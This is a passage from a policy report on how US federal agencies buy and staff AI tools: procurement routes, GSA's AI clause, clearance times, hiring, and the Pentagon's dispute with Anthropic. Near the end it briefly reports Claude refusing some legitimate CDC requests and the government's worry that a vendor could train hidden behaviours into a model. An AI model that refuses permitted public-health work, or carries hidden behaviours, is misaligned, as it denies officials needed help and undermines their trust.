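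The program manager then writes the requirements, such as how soon the summary must appear and which facts it must never omit. Next, staff do market research to find out what companies sell and whether an existing contract covers it. If none does, the agency publishes a solicitation and gives companies time to prepare offers. Its evaluators compare the offers, perhaps test the products, and negotiate. Managers and lawyers review the choice before the contracting officer signs the award, and a losing bidder can still protest.

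### What GAO found

The most detailed evidence on AI purchases comes from GAO's April 2026 study, which examined 13 purchases in depth at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at GSA. GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. It chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the results do not show what is typical across the government.

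Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a FAR contract can take two years to award. They blamed market research requirements and a contract approval process, separate from the ATO, that can take up to a year. They said that at that pace, agencies are no longer buying innovation.

GAO did not publish how long each of the 13 purchases took, so the two-year figure is an estimate by people who were unhappy with the process. It also reflects the FAR as it was before the overhaul that began in 2025. But officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Commerce, said traditional schedules suit AI badly. Army officials gave the example of spending five years developing a system and then only maintaining it.

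Some of the time it takes to buy AI is well spent. For an AI targeting system in a new infantry vehicle, the Army received proposals with license fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused these terms, which a buyer in a hurry might have accepted.

### Two disaster tools

FEMA gave up some control over an AI tool in order to buy it quickly. The agency wanted generative AI to help write parts of hazard mitigation plans, which set out how communities will reduce the damage from future disasters. Officials concluded that a new contract would make them miss key deadlines, so they ordered the tool through the Federal Supply Schedule. But the existing contract limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to do further testing after the award to improve the planning features. For example, FEMA could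 not have made the vendor test a fix if the drafts had kept overlooking mobile homes.

FEMA's other purchase was the tool that assessed damage from aerial images. The agency lacked the rights to share the tool's output, so after a hurricane a state might have had to repeat damage assessments that the software had already done.

The image tool also struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and FEMA officials expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about these problems but kept no record of what they had said, so colleagues who used the same contract for a later disaster might not have known.

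GAO does not attribute the missing data rights to haste, and an agency can make the same mistake in a slow purchase if nobody knows which terms to ask for. GAO also does not explain why FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026, so the decision may have been unrelated to the contracts. But either gap in the contracts would be hard to fix during an emergency, because the agency would have to renegotiate while it needed the tool.

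Fast purchases can also turn out well. The Pentagon first paid for Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as soon as possible. Officials later found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries, and they are adding performance measures before awarding the next contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts so they could test the products before making larger commitments. An agency can do the same if it has time for a second contract.

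### Orders under existing contracts

GSA has already vetted the vendors and negotiated prices on the Federal Supply Schedule, so an agency that orders from it skips much of the work of a new competition. OMB told agencies in July 2025 to buy more of their common goods and services through GSA. An agency that orders from the Schedule has to accept much of what the existing contract contains, as FEMA did, and can buy only the products listed there. A start-up without a Schedule contract must first get one from GSA or find a reseller that has one.

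GSA's OneGov deals made general-purpose chatbots almost free for a year, so agencies hardly needed a budget request to buy them. GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. It added Google's Gemini at $0.47 later that month and Grok at $0.42 in September.

These were introductory prices. In August 2026 FedScoop reported that the deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude would expire at the end of September, with no public plan for what would follow. GSA then announced a new ChatGPT deal but had said nothing about renewing the other two, according to FedScoop.

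Under the new deal, agencies pay for what they use. GSA says that there is no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment, and that state, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms. An emergency office that rarely needs the tool can therefore have a contract in place at almost no cost.

AI use rises during an emergency, which raises its cost. GSA warns that usage costs can grow quickly and advises agencies to set limits. If an agency's limit covers one month of ordinary use and an emergency multiplies use by 20, the agency will reach the limit in a day and a half. Someone would then need the authority and the money to raise it immediately.

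GSA credits OneGov's AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and with expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings figure is little evidence of faster buying, and it may be overstated, because agencies might never have bought so much AI at full price. Wider access matters more for emergencies, because an agency that already has a chatbot does not have to buy one.

OneGov has been less useful for specialized tools from small companies. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026, a year and a half after the program began (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). The company, (US)AI, sells licenses and pilots of its computing platform at a discount until September 2028. It is not the same as USAi, GSA's shared platform. The summarizer's vendor could in principle get a similar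 deal, but it would have to do so before the emergency.

### Other transaction agreements

An other transaction agreement (OTA) lets an agency and a company negotiate most terms from scratch. The company can avoid some requirements that deter newcomers, such as setting up a special accounting system for government work. It can also negotiate who owns the intellectual property. The Pentagon can use OTAs for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, production.

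In July 2025 the Pentagon signed other transaction agreements (OTAs) with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The agreements allowed the department to spend up to $800 million in total but did not commit it to that amount. They also did not by themselves give staff access to AI. GenAI.mil opened five months later with one model.

The flexibility of an OTA means that officials have to decide which protections to include, whereas a FAR contract normally comes with standard ones, such as clauses that let the government examine a contractor's costs. GAO has found that OTAs carry a risk of less accountability and transparency. A hurried official could leave out the right to test a new model or share its output, much as FEMA's contracts did.

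Many agencies cannot use OTAs. On October 1, 2024, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, lost its legal authority to use them. Its officials were still trying to get that authority back in September 2025. Unless Congress has since restored it, two of the agencies most likely to need a new tool in an AI emergency cannot use OTAs to buy one.

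### Features that vendors add

Sometimes an agency gets AI without setting out to buy it. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. An emergency agency's mapping or messaging software might similarly gain a summarizing feature in its next update. This is the fastest route for the buyer because the contract already exists.

The drawback is that the contract may contain no terms about AI. GAO warns of unexpected costs and of "model drift", in which a system gradually becomes less reliable. The agency may have no right to see test results or to refuse an update. The vendor also chooses new features for all its customers, so a feature may be useful but not the one officials need.

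### The overhaul of the FAR

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) and keep only the provisions that are required by law or needed for sound purchasing. The council that maintains the FAR first published new text that agencies could adopt as temporary deviations from the old rules. Nearly all agencies have adopted it, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. So contracting officers are already using most of the new approach, although the formal rules are unfinished.

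The council proposed its first permanent rules in June 2026 and a second group in September. By then it had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings it needs. It has not said when the final rules will take effect. Wakeman (2026) notes in *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* that the changes affect areas ranging from contract protests to security requirements.

The new rules could shorten AI purchases by simplifying how agencies buy commercial products and changing how officials may talk with companies during a competition. OMB (2026) says that a one-page tip sheet will replace five pages of rules on written acquisition plans, and that officials will be able to make some plans orally. For a small order, a manager and a contracting officer might then agree in one meeting on a plan that used to take weeks to draft.

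There is little evidence yet on how much time the overhaul saves agencies. OMB says one change is already saving months, but it applies to audits of payments after the government has ended a contract, so it does not deliver new tools sooner. The overhaul also cannot remove requirements set by law, and it may not affect an agency's own layers of review. If internal sign-offs account for most of the year-long approval at Veterans Affairs, a shorter FAR won't help unless the department also cuts those.

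### GSA's AI clause

FEMA's officials had to work out for themselves which AI terms they needed. Officials at all the agencies in GAO's study said tested contract language would help. At the end of September 2026, GSA issued a standard clause for large language models as a deviation from its own purchasing rules. It took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to the Federal Supply Schedule on November 6.

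GSA's AI contract clause covers products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It overrides any conflicting terms in the vendor's ordinary user agreement, so a contracting officer no longer has to negotiate them away one by one. The contractor must report a serious violation within 72 hours.

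Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes further requirements:

- The vendor must make reasonable efforts to have the model give accurate answers and admit uncertainty.
- It must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the output significantly more biased or less truthful, weakens safeguards or reduces performance.
- The government can run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time.

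If the summarizer's vendor switched to a worse model, the duty officer's agency should therefore hear about it within a week. That would be much better than having a contract with no AI terms. But a week is still slow in a three-week emergency, and the agency will hear only if the vendor notices the problem.

The clause would have solved only some of FEMA's problems. It would have let FEMA test the planning tool, if the tool used a language model, but the notice and testing terms would not have required the vendor to improve it. The clause probably would not have applied to the damage-assessment tool, which analyzed images. The clause's first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general.

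Industry strongly resisted that draft, and GSA published a narrower version in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Companies still objected. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase it in and said that some obligations were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The final version puts duties only on subcontractors that handle government data. A prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract, also does not have to pass requirements about foreign control on to its subcontractors for fully open models, whose code and training data are public. That exception does not cover open-weight models.

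Civil liberties groups and some companies had also objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in the earlier drafts. GSA removed most of this language. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also thought the final version was much better, though he said officials could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause leaves open to interpretation.

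The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the federal market. It is too soon to know whether many will stay away. Large AI companies can probably comply fairly easily. But a small vendor that pays to use another company's model may need promises from the developer before it can sign, and waiting for them could take as long as the standard wording saves.

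### What an agency can buy in days

GAO did not measure how long orders take on the faster routes, so the times below are estimates. They assume the agency uses its ordinary powers, not emergency ones, and they cover only the purchase.

| What the agency wants | Fastest ordinary route | Likely time to buy |
|---|---|---|
| More use of a chatbot it already pays for | A higher spending limit or a larger order | Hours to days |
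| An AI feature in software it already has | The vendor switches the feature on | None, or days if it costs extra |
| A general-purpose chatbot with a OneGov deal | An order under that deal | Days, if the money is available |
| A specialized product in GSA's catalogs | An order after comparing vendors | Weeks to a few months |
| A prototype, for an agency that can use OTAs | A new OTA | Weeks to months |
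| A custom tool, or one that needs unusual testing or data rights | A new FAR contract | Many months, up to about two years |
| A large system that no existing budget covers | A budget request, then a contract | A year and a half or more |

A duty officer's agency might therefore have a signed order for ChatGPT in less than a week. Once the agency had granted an ATO and allowed that use, the officer could paste in unclassified reports and ask for a summary. The dedicated summarizer would take much longer to buy, particularly if it had to connect to the agency's records and produce summaries that FEMA could pass to the states.

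The agency could shorten that wait by placing a small order in a quiet period. It would negotiate data rights, testing and a price for much heavier use while it still had time to bargain. In an emergency, the contracting officer would then only have to increase the order, provided the agency had kept some money in reserve.

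## Clearances, hiring and skills

Even with a contract and an ATO, an agency needs people to run the summarizer. If it breaks on a secret network, only cleared engineers can examine it. The civilian duty officer's agency needs no clearances for its version, but someone there has to connect it to the agency's records, check its output and teach the night shift to use it.

### How a person gets a clearance

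Nobody can apply for a security clearance independently. An agency or a cleared company has to put the person forward for a job that requires access to secrets. The process then has three phases:

1. Initiation: the applicant gives fingerprints and fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, debts, drug use and foreign contacts.
2. Investigation: investigators check criminal, financial and other records. For top secret access, they usually also interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work for the whole government.
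3. Adjudication: a government official weighs the findings and decides whether to trust the applicant.

Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test. Normally only US citizens can hold a clearance, so an AI company has to keep its foreign engineers off classified work.

About 80% of new staff start work before the process ends, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies supplied data. These people start after a preliminary determination, which relies on quick checks of the most revealing records. From April to June 2026, this took an average of 11 days for jobs at the secret level and 24 days for those at the top secret level. But staff still need an interim clearance to access classified information before the final decision. An engineer without one could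 therefore be on the payroll for months and still be unable to enter the room to fix the summarizer.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

Once a sponsor has classified work for a company, the company names its key managers, appoints a security officer, discloses its owners and foreign investors, and signs a security agreement with the government. Its most senior managers also need personnel clearances. If foreign investors could influence the company, DCSA may require changes such as putting cleared American directors in charge of the classified work. Such changes can be difficult for a start-up that raised much of its money abroad.

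A company with a facility clearance still needs approved storage and work areas before it can keep classified information in its own offices. For sensitive compartmented information, it needs an accredited room called a SCIF. A small company can avoid building one by sending its engineers to a government site or borrowing space from a cleared partner, but an engineer called at night then has to travel there before reading any logs.

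A company new to classified work may wait months if its senior managers have no clearances, because each of them has to go through investigation and adjudication.

### How long personnel clearances take

The main official source is the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body that oversees the vetting of federal workers and contractors. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, has published separate Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency figures for contractors.

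| Days from start to decision | Secret level | Top secret level |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, July to September 2024, fastest 90% of cases | 96 | 183 |
| Whole government, slowest quarter since then, fastest 90% | 122 (early 2025) | 220 (summer 2025) |
| Whole government, January to March 2026, fastest 90% | 85 | 148 |
| Government's target | 40 | 75 |
| Defense contractors, latest 2026 figures, average of all cases | 197 | 243 |

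Clearance waits rose after 2024 and then fell, quite sharply for top secret cases. The council projected little change for April to June 2026, so clearances at both levels still take about twice as long as the target.

The contractor figures in the last row are the most relevant to AI companies. They look worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases, which the government traditionally left out. But contractors also wait longer when those cases are excluded. ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 156 days for the fastest 90% of contractors' secret clearances in March, when the figure for the whole government was around 85 to 90 days.

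Much of the delay for contractors comes after the investigation, during adjudication. For a secret clearance, ClearanceJobs reports 21 days for initiation, 59 for the investigation and 117 for adjudication. For top secret, the figures are 20, 97 and 126. Even if DCSA completed every investigation in one day, a contractor would wait an average of 139 days for a secret clearance and 147 for top secret.

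DCSA's use of AI calls for caution. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI for many tiny decisions and then passing the results to a human. AI may well have cut some checks from months to hours, but in the same quarter, DCSA's investigations still averaged 57 days at the secret level and 82 at the top secret level.

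The backlog of investigations has also begun to grow again. It fell from about 259,000 cases in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by the middle of the year, according to the council's main report. The council's supplementary document gives the latest figure as more than 152,000, and the council does not explain the difference. It attributes the increase to new requests from the military and other agencies, and to automated alerts about people who already have clearances. Investigations had not slowed by June, but a larger backlog usually lengthens waits later.

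All these figures are approximate. GAO cites a 2023 review by the intelligence community's inspector general, which found that several intelligence organizations had not recorded their clearance times accurately. Agencies also start counting only when they begin collecting an applicant's information, so the official figures leave out the months a company may spend finding a sponsor.

### Trusted Workforce 2.0

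The government began its current overhaul of vetting, Trusted Workforce 2.0, in 2018. It replaces reinvestigating cleared staff every few years with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check records for new problems. It also simplifies the application form, automates easy decisions and lets agencies reuse one another's vetting.

DCSA stopped offering most periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, which frees investigators for new applicants. In April the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and all other investigating agencies are due to follow by the end of September 2027. Thirty-nine of 68 agencies use software that decides the simplest cases automatically. Use of the new form has barely started, with just over 300 submissions from April to June.

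The council rated its progress "fair" on speed, waste and the experience of applicants. It rated its progress on managing risk "poor" because improvements to continuous vetting are late. Much of the remaining work depends on a new computer system, the National Background Investigation Services. The Pentagon aims to finish developing it in fiscal year 2027, but GAO found that the program has no reliable schedule. GAO also found that average times for a first top secret clearance lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, so the recent improvement has lasted less than a year.

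### What this means for an AI company's engineers

Suppose the summarizer's vendor wins its contract with the military command on January 4, 2027, and immediately nominates five engineers for secret clearances. If each case takes the average time, the engineers will be cleared on July 20. Top secret clearances would take until September 4. The vendor would probably have replaced the model at least once by then.

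Covering a system day and night takes at least about five people, because a week has 168 hours and four people working 40 hours each cover only 160, even if nobody takes a holiday. The last of the five clearances will usually arrive later than average, so the team might not have full cover until the autumn.

The vendor can avoid much of this wait by hiring engineers who already have clearances. Within the War Department, accepting a person's existing vetting takes up to two days. But the supply of cleared engineers is limited, and defense companies compete hard for them. Few of these engineers are likely to know how to repair a large language model. An unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also stop a cleared engineer from moving to a new program. Contractors complained to DCSA that they have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts.

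A vendor can also work through a company that already has cleared staff, as Anthropic did with Palantir. The partner's engineers handle ordinary faults inside the classified network and describe the harder ones to the vendor without revealing classified information. This works well for crashes and login failures, but less well if the model has started leaving important facts out of its summaries, because the best evidence is in the classified reports and the people who understand the model cannot read them.

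A company cannot clear its engineers purely as a precaution either, because without classified work it has no sponsor and no job that requires access. The eight companies with agreements for classified networks can presumably justify clearing more staff now, while a start-up with a useful crisis tool but no such agreement would have to start the process from the beginning.

### Few AI specialists

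The civilian agency's problem is finding people who can install and supervise the summarizer. Brookings measured the demand for such people by searching federal job listings. Of more than 56,000 technical jobs posted since 2016, a little over 1,600, or just under 3%, explicitly mentioned AI skills.

Mentions of AI in technical listings rose and then fell over the period that average covers. No technical listings mentioned AI in 2016, but 184 did in 2021 and 318 in 2024, about 8% of that year's total. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had started a hiring drive for people to build and test AI models, manage AI projects, and handle the legal questions. Officials expected to hire about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and planned to hire another 500 by September 2025.

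Brookings reported in April 2026 that agencies had posted only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. If the figure covers the full 15 months, that is about 128 a year, well under half the 2024 rate.

Job listings are an imperfect measure of how many AI specialists the government hires. One listing can lead to several hires or to none, and a data scientist may work on AI under a job description that never mentions it. Brookings found that listings for some recent jobs meant to speed up AI adoption did not mention AI or even technology. The true number of specialists is therefore probably higher than these figures suggest. These flaws do not explain the fall in AI listings since 2024 as easily, although agencies also posted fewer jobs of every kind.

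### Staff cuts and the Tech Force

In 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees incentives to leave, laid others off and restricted hiring. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that 22 large agencies lost nearly 378,000 employees in 2025 and hired about 127,000. Their combined workforce shrank by more than 11%.

Nobody has published how many AI specialists were among those who left. Brookings points out that many had joined recently and were still on probation, which can last up to three years and makes dismissal easier. The cuts also closed 18F, a team of technologists who built software for other agencies.

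Averages can hide losses in the offices that matter most in an emergency. The Department of Homeland Security shrank by only about 1%, but its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the civilian defense against cyberattacks, lost more than a quarter of its staff. CISA went from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389, according to MeriTalk.

The department now wants to rebuild CISA. In June 2026 its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that this would take about a year, possibly longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he wanted to hire about 600 people, and that in September around 250 prospective hires had tentative offers but no start date. They were waiting for clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). CISA's own clearance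 staff were overworked, and the acting director listed their office among those that needed more people.

For technologists in general, the administration's main answer is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025. It recruits mostly early-career engineers for two years and aimed for 1,000 in its first group. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the actual intake:

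| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| April | OPM begins offering candidates to agencies |
| May | About 200 hired, 10 at work |
| June | About 60 at work |
| November 17 | About 500 at work |

The program has sped up. At its June to November pace of nearly 90 people a month, it would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2027, and OPM insists that it will meet its goal. In May, 200 people had been hired but only 10 were at work, which suggests that finding candidates was not the main difficulty. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing people on board took a long time even after Tech Force had found them. FedRAMP's director, Waterman, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans made hiring difficult. The post led to his temporary suspension.

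Two years is also short for this work. An engineer who needs six months to learn an agency's systems has 18 months left to use that knowledge before taking it elsewhere. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for fellows to stay. In August OPM told all agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans. It also set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early in their careers, according to *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026). Younger staff may know current AI tools better than their managers do, but agencies also need people with enough experience to tell a vendor that its test results are inadequate.

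### Everyday use, caution and training

Ordinary staff are using AI more despite the shortage of specialists. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, reports a Gallup survey from the last quarter of 2025. It found that 43% of public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 17% in mid-2023, compared with 41% of private-company employees.

Only 21% of public employees used AI daily or several times a week, compared with 25% in the private sector. The survey includes state employees, so the federal figures may differ, and the public sector has more desk jobs, where AI is easier to use. Still, the survey is strong evidence against the idea that government workers as a group cannot or will not use AI. At OPM, which has invested heavily in training, more than 80% of staff use AI in some way, according to the agency's *Time for a check up*.

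Frequent use is a better measure of readiness for a crisis than whether staff have tried the tools. A duty officer who used a chatbot twice last year has probably not learned how it fails, and may have to learn that during an emergency such as a flood.

Managers' support seems to make a large difference to how often employees use AI. In public organizations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees with strongly supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. Some of this gap may arise because managers encourage AI where it is already useful. But the gap also fits technologists' reports to Brookings that they needed a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment. Only 37% of public employees said their organization had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector.

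Officials already had personal reasons to avoid new tools. Brookings adds that staff may hesitate to adopt AI because DOGE openly linked it to job cuts, and it could be used to justify removing them. If so, the administration has weakened its own campaign for faster adoption.

GSA offers AI courses, but Brookings found that staff have little incentive to take them on top of their normal work. Brookings recommends different training for specialists, leaders and everyone else, with time set aside for it and credit in annual evaluations. Gallup has found that many employees with access to AI don't use it because they can't see how it applies to their jobs. For them, an hour with a colleague using AI on their own work, such as summarizing last year's storm reports, would probably be more useful than a general course.

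### If every approval took one day

If every security and contract step took one day, the civilian agency could sign a contract for the summarizer on Monday and have its FedRAMP certification and ATO by Wednesday. The table shows what could still delay the summarizer, as a way to test whether people or paperwork limit adoption more. The times for connecting data, testing and training are estimates.

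| What remains | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Teaching staff to use a general chatbot | Hours to days |
| Testing and assessing a high-impact use | A few weeks, if reviewers and test data are ready |
| Connecting a specialized tool to the agency's records | Weeks to months |
| Hiring an engineer to make that connection | Months |
| Getting approval to survey the public about the tool | Six to nine months |
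| Getting money that no existing budget contains | A year and a half or more |

The survey needs approval because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires OMB's consent and public comment before an agency sends some kinds of questions to the public. An agency could deploy the summarizer without the survey, but might struggle to learn whether people found the resulting warnings clear.

Paperwork seems to have limited the adoption of general-purpose chatbots more than a shortage of willing users did. Military staff signed up for GenAI.mil in large numbers before ChatGPT was available on it, so a lack of interest cannot explain that delay.

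Specialized tools face different barriers. EY (2026), a consultancy, surveyed federal leaders about what prevents wider use of AI. The most common answer was the difficulty of connecting it to old computer systems (48%), followed by shortages of skills and training (44%). EY sells help with both problems, but the agencies' own inventories are consistent with its findings. Among tools for which the inventories give details, agencies had worked without contractors on about half of those still in development, but only 28% of those in full operation. Brookings suggests that agencies may have recently become better at building their own tools, or that they may be able to build prototypes but not turn them into working services. If the second explanation is right, many of these projects would remain stuck even with faster approvals.

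On the secret network, the effect of one-day paperwork depends on whether it includes clearances. If clearances also took one day, the vendor's engineers could start almost immediately, and the remaining work would resemble the civilian agency's. If only the contract and the ATO became faster, the wait for a secret clearance, which averages six and a half months, would probably become the longest step for a new vendor.

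The two limits are also hard to separate in practice, because people do the paperwork. An ATO could take a day only if an agency had assessors with no other work waiting. A shortage of staff can also prolong itself. CISA needs new staff to relieve its overworked clearance office, but those recruits cannot start until someone has cleared them.

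## Approved suppliers that were later removed

An agency can lose access to an AI tool even after completing procurement, security approval and clearance. In February 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Trump administration ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude. In June, an export control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all customers for almost three weeks.

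### Claude's approvals and the dispute over terms

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received FedRAMP High (now Class D), IL4 and IL5 authorizations. By then the military was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners.

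The terms for military use of Claude allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

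The next afternoon President Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies already using it, such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said its contract also ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. But in his announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, referred only to "human responsibility for the use of force", which is closer to existing Pentagon policy than to Anthropic's prohibition. The Pentagon had offered Anthropic some of the wording it wanted, but Anthropic thought the Pentagon could still set the limits aside.

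### How agencies and contractors lost Claude

Many civilian agencies acted before the six months were up. GSA suspended Claude on USAi immediately, and OPM blocked access the same day. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to authorize a Claude model. Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks for all its staff. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, then told employees on March 2 to find out what depended on it and look for alternatives.

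The announcement went further than a ban on Claude in military systems. Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department later gave a narrower account in court. The department said the directives did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, and that the designation did not stop them from using it under a general license to write software for the Pentagon.

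By then some companies had begun to drop Claude. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. If the summarizer's vendor had built its product on Claude, it could have lost its civilian customer because of a military contract dispute unrelated to summarizing disaster reports.

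### The government's case and the company's case

The government argues that elected leaders and their commanders, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. The Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to depending on a company that could refuse. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael feared the company might change or disable the model when troops needed it.

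Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks the military cannot base its plans on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous, and that existing law was not written with the surveillance AI makes possible in mind. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

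The government then put more weight on the risk that Anthropic could train unwanted behavior into the next version of Claude. This risk is real for AI models, because testers cannot find every hidden behavior. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. It said the difference was that it had lost trust in Anthropic. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon had worked with it for two years under the same restrictions without recording any such concern. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

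The government also cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nothing suggests sabotage, but a model's safeguards against misuse in biology could also block a public health official during an outbreak, so agencies should test crisis tools for such refusals beforehand.

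### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The older law, Section 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
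| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Set aside | In force, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In California, Judge Lin found that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, because the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to civilian agencies, and she found that eight of them had acted unlawfully in carrying it out.

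The D.C. Circuit interpreted the events differently, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 act even if its motives are good. It accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but said that the military could not keep using old models "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic would shape each new one. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same threat.

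Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a victory would not put Claude back on military networks. Judge Lin and Anthropic both accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The lawsuits concern whether the Pentagon may also blacklist Anthropic, so they offer little protection to an official who depends on Claude.

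Anthropic still has ties to the rest of the government. While the lawsuits continued, several agencies worked with the company on Mythos, its model for cybersecurity, and NASA and the NSA reportedly began using the model in April.

### The models withdrawn in June

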